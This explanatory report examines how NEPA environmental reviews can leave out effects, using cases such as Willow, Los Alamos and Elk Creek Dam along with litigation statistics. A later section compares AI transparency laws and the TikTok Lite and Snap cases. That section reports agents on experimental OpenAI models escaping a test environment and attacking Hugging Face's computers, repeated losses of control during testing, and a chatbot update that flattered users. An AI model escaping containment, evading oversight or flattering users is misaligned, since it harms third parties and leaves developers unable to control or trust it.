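
An agency can finish a review before making its decision and still leave out effects such as those of the mine. Over fifty years, Congress, the courts and the Council on Environmental Quality developed rules that help outsiders get missing effects added back. Whether a rule "worked" depends on whether one counts a challenger's win in court, the agency's changes to the document, or its changes to the project.

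A court challenge to the Smokey Project, a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of Californian forest to reduce wildfire risk, changed the environmental review but apparently not the plan. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* recounts that an environmental group sued the Forest Service in 2013 over the northern spotted owl. In 2017, a judge found that the service had not examined the owl's habitat closely enough, and stopped the work. The service supplied the missing information, the judge lifted the order in 2018, and an appeals court sided with the service in 2019. In 2020, before work began in earnest, the largest fire in California's history burned across all the project's land. The institute thinks the delay probably harmed the owl more than the thinning would have, but concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire.

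The table applies the same three questions to one case under each of five rules.

| Rule | Case | Did a challenger win? | Did the document change? | Did the project change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early public notice | Coal terminal, Washington State | No ruling needed | The state's study widened; the federal one did not | It ended for another reason |
| Written answers to comments | Los Alamos laboratory | No ruling needed | Yes | Yes |
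| Comparison with taking no action | Willow oil project, Alaska | Yes | Yes | In part, for several reasons |
| Disclosure of missing information | Herbicides in northwestern forests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updating when facts change | Elk Creek Dam, Oregon | No, on this rule | The agency added a report | Not because of this rule |

### Public notice and written answers

An agency that plans a full statement begins with scoping, in which it issues a public notice that describes the project and invites comments on what to study. The agency then publishes a draft, invites comments again, and revises the draft where necessary before it issues the final version (Ruple and Race, 2020, *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*). An effect is easiest to add during scoping, because the agency has not yet written the draft.

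In 2012, the Army Corps of Engineers, Washington State and a county asked the public what they should study before deciding on a coal export terminal at Cherry Point. They received about 125,000 comments, many of them about coal trains and the emissions from burning the coal overseas. The state decided to study both, while the Corps kept the federal study narrower. Scoping, as this stage is called, lets outsiders point out a missing effect, but each agency still decides whether to study it. In 2016, the Corps refused the permit because the terminal would have interfered with the Lummi Nation's treaty fishing rights, and nobody finished the state's wider study.

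A duty to answer comments puts more pressure on the agency. Under the council's 1978 regulations, an agency had to respond to comments on a draft statement by revising the draft or explaining why it would not. If it ignored a serious comment, a judge could find the omission just by comparing the comments with the responses.

The Department of Energy's 1998 draft study of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in New Mexico did not analyse a large wildfire. Commenters pointed this out, and the final 1999 version included one. The laboratory then cleared trees and brush around vulnerable buildings, including some that held radioactive material. In May 2000, a planned burn in a nearby park got out of control and spread over more than 40,000 acres, including part of the laboratory's land, but the main nuclear buildings survived. Firefighters and the wind also affected the result. Still, this is a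 rare case in which a comment led, without a lawsuit, to a new analysis and then to a physical change that a disaster soon tested.

Since 2023, NEPA itself has required agencies to ask for comments on alternatives, effects and relevant studies in the notice for a full statement. The detailed duty to answer comments was in the regulations that the council withdrew in 2025. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) reports that the council's new guidance urges agencies to seek public comment only when the law requires it. The December 2026 act's limits on who may sue make commenting more important, but they also protect an agency whose notice leaves out the part that matters, such as a mine, because people can't comment on something they don't know about.

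### Comparison with taking no action

A full statement must compare the project with what would happen if the agency did nothing. As with the mine that would supposedly open anyway, this comparison can hide harm if the agency assumes that refusing the project would make no difference, an assumption agencies have made about oil.

Suppose a new oil field would produce 100 barrels. If the agency assumes that other producers would replace all 100, it will conclude that refusing the field saves no emissions. But if they would replace only 90, and higher prices would lead people to burn 10 fewer, approving the field adds the emissions from those 10. An agency can therefore describe the field accurately and still get its effect on the climate wrong if it wrongly predicts what would happen without the field.

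In 2020, the Bureau of Land Management approved Willow, a large oil project in Arctic Alaska, using a model that left out the project's effect on foreign oil consumption. A federal judge cancelled the approval in 2021, partly because of that omission. The bureau's new study included the effect, and in 2023 the bureau approved three drill sites instead of the five the company wanted. The judge had also criticised how the bureau treated polar bears and protected areas, so the corrected emissions were not the only reason to change the project.

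The bureau still approved Willow, as NEPA allows, and opponents sued again. According to Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the new emissions analysis in 2025. But the bureau had built its list of alternatives around full development of the company's leases, then approved a version that departed from that standard. The court ruled that the bureau had not adequately explained this departure, though the approval stayed in force.

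### Disclosure of missing information

Sometimes nobody knows how bad an effect could be. An agency that writes only "the effect is uncertain" may be correct, but the reader learns nothing about what may be the most important possibility. The council's 1978 regulations required an agency to get the missing information if it was essential to the choice and available at a reasonable cost. If the cost was exorbitant, or no known scientific method could provide the information, the agency could go ahead, but it had to include a "worst case analysis" and state how likely that case was.

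The worst-case rule had a large effect on herbicide spraying in the forests of the Pacific Northwest, where federal agencies sprayed to help young trees grow. In 1983, the Ninth Circuit held that the Bureau of Land Management had to analyse the possibility that the chemicals caused cancer, because scientists were uncertain whether they could. Court orders soon stopped spraying by both the bureau and the Forest Service. The Forest Service finished a new study for Oregon and Washington in 1988, which estimated the health risks. It then adopted a programme that emphasised prevention and used herbicides only when other methods were inadequate. The ban on spraying had given the agency a strong reason to compromise, so the change was probably due to both the worst-case rule and the court's power to stop the work.

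The village of False Pass had relied on the same rule in its challenge to the Alaskan lease sale.

Critics objected that a worst case has no natural limit. To the collapse of a mine's waste dam, for example, someone could always add a flood, and then a village festival on the same day. In 1986, the council accepted the objection and replaced the rule. An agency that could not get important information now had to state that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible harm using generally accepted scientific methods. The new rule still covered unlikely disasters, provided that the analysis was based on credible evidence and not pure conjecture.

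The change reached the Supreme Court in *Robertson*, a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State's Methow Valley. The state's wildlife agency had said that the resort, and the private building it would attract, might more than halve a herd of over 30,000 deer. The Forest Service estimated a loss of about 15 percent. The Ninth Circuit had ordered a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the council had validly withdrawn the rule requiring one and that NEPA itself did not require it.

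The challengers therefore lost the case. But the Forest Service had summarised the state's view in its final statement, so an official could see that the loss might be more than three times the agency's estimate. The 1986 rule works best in cases like this, where someone outside the agency has already produced a competing figure.

The Macondo blowout shows a weakness in the rule. It was the kind of unlikely disaster the rule was meant to cover, and the earlier Ixtoc blowout was credible evidence that one could happen. But a duty to disclose missing information has little effect when a review's author believes an earlier study already supplied it.

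The council kept a version of the 1986 rule until it withdrew all its regulations in April 2025. Part of the older rule remains in the 2023 amendments to NEPA. Under those amendments, an agency choosing a level of review need not do new research unless the results are essential to a choice among alternatives and the cost and time are not unreasonable. The amendments don't require an agency to list what it doesn't know, so whether it must do so now depends mainly on its own procedures.

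Courts may still object when an agency ignores uncertainty. Danko and colleagues report that in a 2025 case about the federal programme that controls predators, the Ninth Circuit faulted an environmental assessment for not engaging with contrary science. The court ruled shortly before the Supreme Court, in *Seven County*, told judges to defer more to agencies, so an agency might win the same argument now.

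### Updating a study when facts change

*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), decided the same day as *Robertson*, concerned a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon, the last of three that the Army Corps of Engineers planned in the Rogue River basin. The Corps had supplemented its original study in 1980. After that, state biologists suggested in a document that the dam would harm fish downstream, and a federal soil survey implied that the water might be muddier than the Corps had predicted. Environmental groups sued because the Corps would not write a second supplement.

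The Supreme Court held that an agency's duty to consider new information continues after it has approved a project. The agency must supplement its study if two conditions hold:

- Some of the federal action remains to be done.
- The new information shows that the remaining action will have significant effects that the agency has not already considered.

An agency doesn't have to write a supplement every time new information appears, or it might never finish. Judges should also accept its technical judgment about whether the information is significant, if it has examined the information carefully. The Corps won on that basis because, after the groups sued, its experts examined both documents and explained in a report why they did not change the conclusions. Still, the evidence entered the record with a written answer, which might not have happened without the lawsuit.

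The Ninth Circuit had also faulted the Corps' analysis of the three dams' combined effects, and the Supreme Court left that part of the ruling in place. Work on Elk Creek Dam stopped when it was about one-third complete, and in 2008 the Corps cut a notch through it so that fish could pass. The case is therefore better evidence for rules against splitting projects than for the duty to update.

The duty also ends when the federal action does. Off-road driving increased on an area of public land after the Bureau of Land Management approved a plan for it. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the bureau didn't have to supplement its study, because approving the plan had completed the action. So a change in how people use a place can fall outside the rule even if it causes most of the harm.

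*Marsh* relied on NEPA's purpose as well as on the council's regulation, so the duty probably still applies now that the regulation has been withdrawn. It would be weaker if the December 2026 act kept the clause on disregarding later research.

### Who may sue

A court can enforce these rules only if a challenger has standing. The challenger must have suffered, or soon face, a concrete and particular injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In August 2026, the Supreme Court applied the injury requirement strictly in a dispute over the White House ballroom.

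In October 2025, the government demolished the East Wing to make room for a 90,000-square-foot ballroom. The National Trust for Historic Preservation sued, and in August 2026 Millett and Garcia upheld an order that stopped most above-ground construction (*National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*). The government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

The trust's standing depended on one member, Alison Hoagland, an expert on historic architecture who lives in Washington and expects to visit the area around the White House about once a month. Hoagland said that the new building's size and height would injure her aesthetic, cultural and historical interests. The Supreme Court majority in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) concluded that this was probably not enough, because distaste for a building is not a concrete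 injury. It contrasted Hoagland with people in an earlier case who had stopped fishing and swimming in a polluted river. The majority reasoned that if offence alone were enough, almost anyone could challenge almost any government action they disliked.

Chief Justice John Roberts and three other justices dissented. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the court had accepted that a wish to observe an animal, "even for purely esthetic purposes", could support standing. The dissenters saw no good reason to treat the view of a historic building differently. The majority answered that a recognised interest is necessary for standing but not sufficient. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) agrees with the dissenters that the majority misapplied *Lujan*.

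None of these rulings decided a NEPA claim, so the case provides no evidence on whether the ballroom's environmental review was adequate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*, the trust's first complaint alleged an inadequate assessment, the lack of a full statement, and improper segmentation. The trust dropped the segmentation claim later that month. The order against construction was based on the lack of congressional approval, and the Supreme Court considered standing when it suspended the order.

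Standing still matters for enforcement. Someone whose well may run dry can presumably still sue, and so can the golfers who use East Potomac Park. But if an agency leaves out damage to a view or a historic place, there may now be nobody with standing to object. Standing also depends on who is injured and how directly, not on the total harm, so an important component may give no single person a strong claim if its harm is distant or spread thinly over millions of people.

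### How far judges defer, and what they can order

WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of rulings that applied the 2025 decision and found that agencies had won more than 80 percent of the cases. In some cases, judges did not require the agency to explain why it left an effect out, but inferred where it had drawn the line and deferred to it. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to expose omissions, because the agency doesn't have to give a reason that anyone could check.

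Agencies lost some cases. One court rejected a Forest Service study because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on. Another found that the service had built growth projections into its statement of a project's purpose, which ruled out reasonable alternatives. Agencies also risked losing when they skipped cumulative effects or excluded obviously adjacent projects, but WilmerHale expects that risk to decline as courts begin reviewing work done under the new procedures.

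The lost regulations could matter as much as the extra deference. Carlton Fields (2025) counted 17 rulings on the merits of NEPA claims in the first months after *Seven County*. In all 17, the challengers relied at least partly on council or agency regulations. With the council's regulations gone, challengers will have fewer binding rules to cite.

Until December 2026, a judge who found a violation could choose among several remedies. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025) describes vacatur, which cancels the approval, as the "ordinary" one. Courts typically used it when the agency had done no review before acting, or when the error cast serious doubt on the decision. They could also send the study back to the agency and leave the approval in force, after weighing how serious the error was against the disruption that cancelling would cause. Injunctions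 were less common and harder to get.

Judges were already moving away from vacatur. Danko and colleagues found three appeals in 2025 in which the remedy was the deciding issue, and the courts left the approvals in place in all three. WilmerHale advised developers that starting construction can strengthen the argument against cancellation. The advice may be legally sound, but it encourages the early spending that the judge in the Dakota Access case had warned about.

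The December 2026 act removed the choice for NEPA violations. A challenger can now win, and the agency can improve its document, while the builder finishes the project. Supporters of the act have a fair point that the old remedies could do more than correct a document. *Remedies in NEPA Litigation* observes that they could delay a project until its developer gave up, although NEPA imposed only procedures. But the same pressure may have helped at Willow and in the northwestern forests, where a court had stopped the work before the agency changed its plans.

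### What the litigation figures measure

Estimates of how often people sue vary widely because researchers divide by different totals. Ruple and Race studied 1,499 court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that about one in 450 NEPA decisions led to litigation. Most of those decisions were exclusions for small projects. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) covers only major projects, 355 of them, that completed a federal study between 2010 and 2018. Of those that needed a full statement, 28 percent faced a lawsuit before development, and 89 percent of these suits included a NEPA claim. Of all the solar projects in the sample, nearly two-thirds faced litigation.

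According to the Breakthrough Institute, full environmental impact statements make up about 1 percent of reviews but 37 percent of district court rulings. Categorical exclusions, the reviews in which agencies study least, are much more common but rarely reach court. Only two of the 32 appeals that Danko and colleagues examined for 2025 involved one.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 appeals. Supporters of the December 2026 act cited the delays from those appeals. The table compares the study's overall result with those of other counts.

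| Source | Rulings counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Institute, appeals | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Agencies won about 80% |
| Breakthrough Institute, trial courts and appeals | More than 1,400 cases | 26% of rulings found a flaw and ordered the agency to fix it |
| Danko and colleagues | 31 appeals, 2025 | Agencies won 22, lost 3 and had mixed results in 6 |
| Carlton Fields | 17 rulings after *Seven County*, to August 2025 | Agencies won 14 |
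| WilmerHale | Dozens of rulings in the year after *Seven County* | Agencies won more than 80% |

These figures all measure the first kind of success, a win in court, so they don't show how many reviews left something out. In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), the legal scholar Eric Biber points out that the Breakthrough Institute's newer dataset misses cases that produced no published ruling, such as some that settled. An agency may well be more likely to settle when it knows it has made a bad mistake. Biber adds that a low win rate doesn't prove that most suits are frivolous.

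Challengers also choose which cases to bring. Ruple and Race cite earlier research in which environmental plaintiffs won 35 percent of their district court cases, while other plaintiffs won 16 percent. They infer that environmental groups avoid weak cases. After *Seven County*, one group told Inside EPA that it had become even more cautious (*Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses*, 2025).

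This caution could hide a large change in the law. Suppose challengers used to bring 100 cases a year and win 20. The law then becomes less favorable to them, so they would win only 8 of the same 100. If they bring only their 40 strongest cases and win those 8, their success rate is still 20 percent, even though 12 more faulty reviews go uncorrected each year.

Ruple and Race also found that agencies that spent less time on their full statements were more likely to be sued. Rushed work may leave more out, which would be an argument against strict deadlines. But agencies differ in the projects they handle and in how many organised opponents they have, so the comparison can't separate the effect of time from the effects of these differences.

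### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Reviews can also be tested by checking whether their predictions came true. Culhane and Friesema, who had studied NEPA in its early years, later carried out the best-known American audit of this kind with Janice Beecher, *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987). They took 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements and checked in the field what had happened. Fewer than a third of the outcomes clearly matched the forecast, but few forecasts were clearly wrong, because many were too vague to disprove. For example, almost any outcome would fit a forecast that a road will have "some effect on wildlife".

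Ralf Buckley's *How Accurate Are Environmental Impact Predictions?* (1991) used only Australian predictions that were specific enough to test. Their accuracy averaged 44 percent overall, 33 percent where the harm turned out worse than predicted, and 53 percent elsewhere. The largest newer evidence covers only traffic forecasts. *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (Erhardt and colleagues, 2020) compared predicted and actual traffic on more than 1,000 road projects. Actual traffic averaged about 6 percent below forecast, and the typical forecast was about 17 percent too high or too low. These errors matter for environmental reviews because planners use traffic forecasts to estimate noise and air pollution.

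These audits can include only projects that somebody built and measured. More importantly, an auditor who starts from an assessment's forecasts can't score an effect the assessment never mentioned. Suppose an agency predicts that an access road to a mine will cause 3.6 units of harm, but leaves out the mine itself. If the road causes exactly 3.6 units, the assessment would get a perfect score, even if the mine causes another 20. To measure omissions, a researcher would have to start from the harm that occurred and look for it in the earlier assessment.

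The evidence on whether reviews change projects is even thinner. In *Toward NEPA performance*, Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues (2022) found that most studies of environmental assessments either ask practitioners for their opinions or examine at most two dozen documents. Although many of these practitioners work in the process themselves, and so may not be impartial, they consistently consider it valuable.

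Emerson and colleagues describe two studies of whether environmental reviews affect decisions, which reached opposite results. Ginger and Mohai examined several hundred statements about proposed wilderness areas and found that the process had little effect on what agencies decided. Ruple and Capone examined 16 statements on oil and gas and found that the expected damage fell substantially between the draft and the final version. The results may differ partly because Congress makes the final decision on wilderness areas, whereas the agency that writes an oil and gas statement also decides on the project.

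The oil and gas result is encouraging because the improvement happened while the agencies could still change the projects. But the figures are the agencies' own predictions, not measurements of damage, and the sample of 16 is small and comes from one industry. An agency or company that expects to make concessions could also start with a more damaging draft than it wants.

Neither study has a comparison group of similar projects that went through no review. Such projects are hard to find because NEPA has applied to every federal agency since 1970. Comparing projects that had a full statement with projects that an agency excluded would not solve the problem, because agencies usually study larger and riskier projects more. Biber suggests that researchers take every proposed project of one kind, such as power lines, and record what review each received, whether anyone sued, and whether it went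 ahead. Even that would miss projects that people chose not to propose because they expected a review to go badly.

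## What current AI rules require of developers

System cards began as voluntary documents, but governments now require large AI developers to produce something similar. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act covers the models, while the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their services, including any AI they build in. Under all four laws, the company writes its own assessment.

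### Four laws compared

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report with each new or "substantially modified" model, and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a basic report on matters such as intended uses, and the act's penalties don't apply to them. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis called the approach of *SB 53* "very light-touch".

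New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it into line with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can add reporting rules, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers will need to file a "disclosure statement" before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement lists owners and contact details but doesn't cover the model's risks.

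The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act's safety duties apply to models that pose "systemic risks", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The act is vague about how to meet these duties, so a code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

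The DSA regulates services instead of models. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how their design and use could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, children or public health. They must also do so before adding any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and code | DSA |
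|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025; fines for these models since August 2026 | Since August 2023 for the first large platforms |
| What it covers | Models above 10²⁶ operations | The same | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Services with 45 million monthly EU users |
| Does internal deployment count? | Only in the framework and in confidential summaries to the state | The same | Risk management begins before release, but the full report is due at release | No |
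| When may a developer reuse earlier work? | The developer's framework decides what needs a new report | The same | When a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model | No specific rule |
| When is the document due? | By release | By release | By the time the model goes on the market | Yearly, and before a critical new function |
| What may the company withhold? | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation | The same | The regulator gets the full report; the public gets a summary at most | The regulator gets the full report; the public version may omit confidential matters |
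| Who checks it? | The attorney general; an emergency office reviews incident reports | The new office and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators in some cases | The European Commission and a yearly independent auditor |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6 percent of worldwide turnover |

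For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.002 percent of turnover. The maximum would be $1.5 billion under the AI Act and $3 billion under the DSA.

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts part of a report to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing. But the rule applies only to information the developer wrote down. If a developer never assessed the risk of connecting a model to the internet, this rule does not require it to explain the omission.

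SB 53 also forbids frontier developers, large and small, to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An accurate report could still mislead by leaving out the main danger, so the attorney general might be able to use this clause against an omission, but a court would first have to accept that the omission made some other statement misleading.

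### Harms below the Californian threshold

California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, none would count, because each incident would involve only one death. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, would have been outside the definition for similar reasons. Lawmakers had good reason to concentrate on the worst cases, but the part of a mass-market product that matters could be one that does a little harm to a great many people.

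A different gap became visible in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

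Yet the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which credits Politico. This is because the act defines "deploy" as giving a model to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps to itself. The act also defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Two of the four kinds require death or bodily injury, and a third requires catastrophic harm. The fourth is the closest to what happened, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

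Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint's caption cited California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The allegations are unproven, but the choice of laws suggests that, in SB 53's first year, the state found older, more general statutes better suited to the most prominent AI accident within its borders.

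SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model evades oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so a business whose servers an escaped model might attack can't read them. New York's version is slightly stricter because the state must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one.

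*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the general design. Developers have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to choose their own methods and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The paper argues that governments would otherwise have to choose between regulating on poor evidence and waiting too long. It also argues that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack supports the second point, because the state can't start checking until someone tells it there is something to check.

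According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), other states have begun to copy the model, and Illinois has enacted its own law. Barmann notes that a broad AI bill was before the US Congress in mid-November. A federal law could preempt SB 53.

### When is a model "substantially modified"?

Developers change their models often, but SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" one. The act doesn't define that phrase, but requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough. As with New York City's hiring law and Canada's questionnaire, the organisation that would have to comply makes the first decision about whether the duty applies.

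The text allows two readings. The developer's published test may determine what "substantially" means, since the legislature presumably meant the test to be used. Or the framework may only describe the developer's practice, leaving a court to decide what the word means. The wording gives the second reading some support, because the duty to report isn't limited to changes that the developer considers substantial. But no official has to approve the test in advance, so the developer's reading applies unless the attorney general sues.

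Suppose a framework calls a model substantially modified if its training computation grows fourfold or its score on a hacking test rises by 10 points. The developer then releases two updates:

- **An update that passes.** It gives the model a warmer tone, using 1 percent more computation, and the hacking score stays the same. The developer publishes no new report. It has complied, even if the warmer tone turns out to be flattery.
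- **An update that fails.** It raises the hacking score by 15 points. The developer publishes the report three weeks after release, but the law required it by the day of release.

If the framework had mentioned only computation, the developer could argue that the second update needed no report. The act also leaves open which earlier version to use as the baseline. If a developer compares each update only with the version before it, a series of small changes could add up to a large one without requiring a report.

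It is also unclear whether adding a new tool modifies a model. Giving an old model a live internet connection changes the harm it could do, even though its parameters stay the same. SB 53 defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system" that varies in its autonomy, so the attorney general could argue that adding autonomy modifies the model. A developer would reply that the act separately mentions "other software" that people may combine with a model, so that software must not be part of the model itself.

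Another exception is that giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A laboratory can therefore send an unfinished model to fifty specialists without first publishing a report on it, which is reasonable. The exception is less clear for a release like the "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google soon opened to free users. A developer that did the same now might argue that the public was evaluating the model, but most of those users were presumably looking for answers rather than trying to evaluate it.

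The act does require a developer to follow its own framework, and a developer that doesn't can face a penalty. The first public dispute over this requirement came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "High", and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

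Both sides were arguing about a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework along with a justification. Because the developer must comply with its framework, careful lawyers will tend to recommend vague promises, which are harder to enforce than precise ones and give the developer a defence.

New York's act uses the same phrase, and the two updates above would have the same result there from January. Even with a flawless report, the developer could break New York's law by forgetting to file its disclosure statement, which would cost it $1,000 a day.

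### When is a model "similarly safe or safer"?

The European code sets a wider scope for what developers should assess. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), risk assessment continues throughout a model's lifecycle. The chapter applies to model providers, not to makers of AI systems, but providers should still consider the software that people are likely to build around their models.

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory to the EU's AI code of practice must give the AI Office a report on the model's systemic risks and safeguards, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says a developer needn't publish a summary of its report if the model is "similarly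 safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For such a model, the developer can also skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Unlike SB 53, the code sets out a test. The developer applies it separately to each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, and compares the new model with a "safe reference model". The reference must either have gone through the code's full process or have been on the market before the code appeared, and the developer must know enough about it to make a fair comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

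1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

Suppose a developer makes a smaller, cheaper version of a fully assessed model. The new version keeps the same safeguards and tools, and scores 48 on a hacking benchmark where the original scored 55. The developer could probably rely on the earlier assessment of hacking risk and have its outside evaluators work on something new.

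Suppose the developer doesn't change the reference model but lets it work unattended for days with a live internet connection. Its benchmark score is still 55, so it meets the second condition. It fails the third because the connection gives it new ways to do damage, and it probably fails the first too. Under SB 53, the same change might not count as a modification. The European test is better here because it covers the setting as well as the model.

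These conditions come close to those for sound reuse, which concern capability, safeguards, use and a test that could detect a difference. The code is weakest on the test, because a lightweight benchmark may be too small to detect one. If the benchmark has 200 questions and both models answer about half of them correctly, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 10 points in either direction. Developers following the code must allow for this kind of uncertainty with a safety margin, but they choose its size.

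The exemption also removes two of the checks most likely to catch a mistake. A developer that wrongly judges its model to be similar doesn't need an outside evaluator, who might have found the difference, or a published summary, which might have led readers to question the judgment. The AI Office still receives the developer's report, but catching the mistake then depends on how closely its staff read the comparison. The reference model may also be a weak basis for comparison. If it was on sale before July 2025, it may never have had a full assessment under the code, and a later developer could rely on a study as incomplete as the one for the Macondo well.

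### TikTok Lite

The oldest duty in the table also has the clearest enforcement record. In April 2024, TikTok launched a second app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme let users collect points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, suspected that paying people to watch could encourage addictive use, particularly by children. On April 17, it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over the risk assessment that the company should have made before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline, and on April 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it might order TikTok to suspend the programme across the EU. TikTok replied that the rewards were only for adults and that it limited how much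 viewing could earn points, but the Commission doubted that its age checks worked.

TikTok suspended the programme two days later. On August 5, 105 days after the case opened, the Commission accepted the company's promise to permanently withdraw the programme from the EU and not to launch another that would get round the commitment. The promise is legally binding, so breaking it would itself violate the DSA. The Commission closed the case without fining TikTok or deciding whether it had broken the law.

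The case moved fast because the Commission only needed to establish whether a document existed on the day of the launch. It did not have to prove that rewards cause addiction or find the weak paragraph in a long study. The threat of suspension also mattered, since TikTok would have lost the programme while it contested the case.

But the outcome is little guide to the quality of assessments. If TikTok had written a superficial one in March and launched on the same day, it might have kept its programme for much longer. The Commission also did not settle what "critical impact" means. Platforms still have to guess about cases that fall between changing the colour of a button, which plainly needs no new assessment, and starting a chat companion for teenagers, which plainly does. A platform that launches such a companion in May and first assesses it in August's yearly report has broken the rule.

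### Snap's My AI

The UK's data protection regulator examined Snap, the owner of the messaging app Snapchat, which had added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Paying subscribers in the UK got the chatbot on February 27, 2023, and everyone else got it on April 19. British law requires a company to do a data protection impact assessment before it starts to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Snap did write one before the launch.

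The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began investigating in June. In October, it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, provisionally finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of using generative AI, especially for users aged 13 to 17. The ICO warned that Snap might have to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had adequately assessed those risks.

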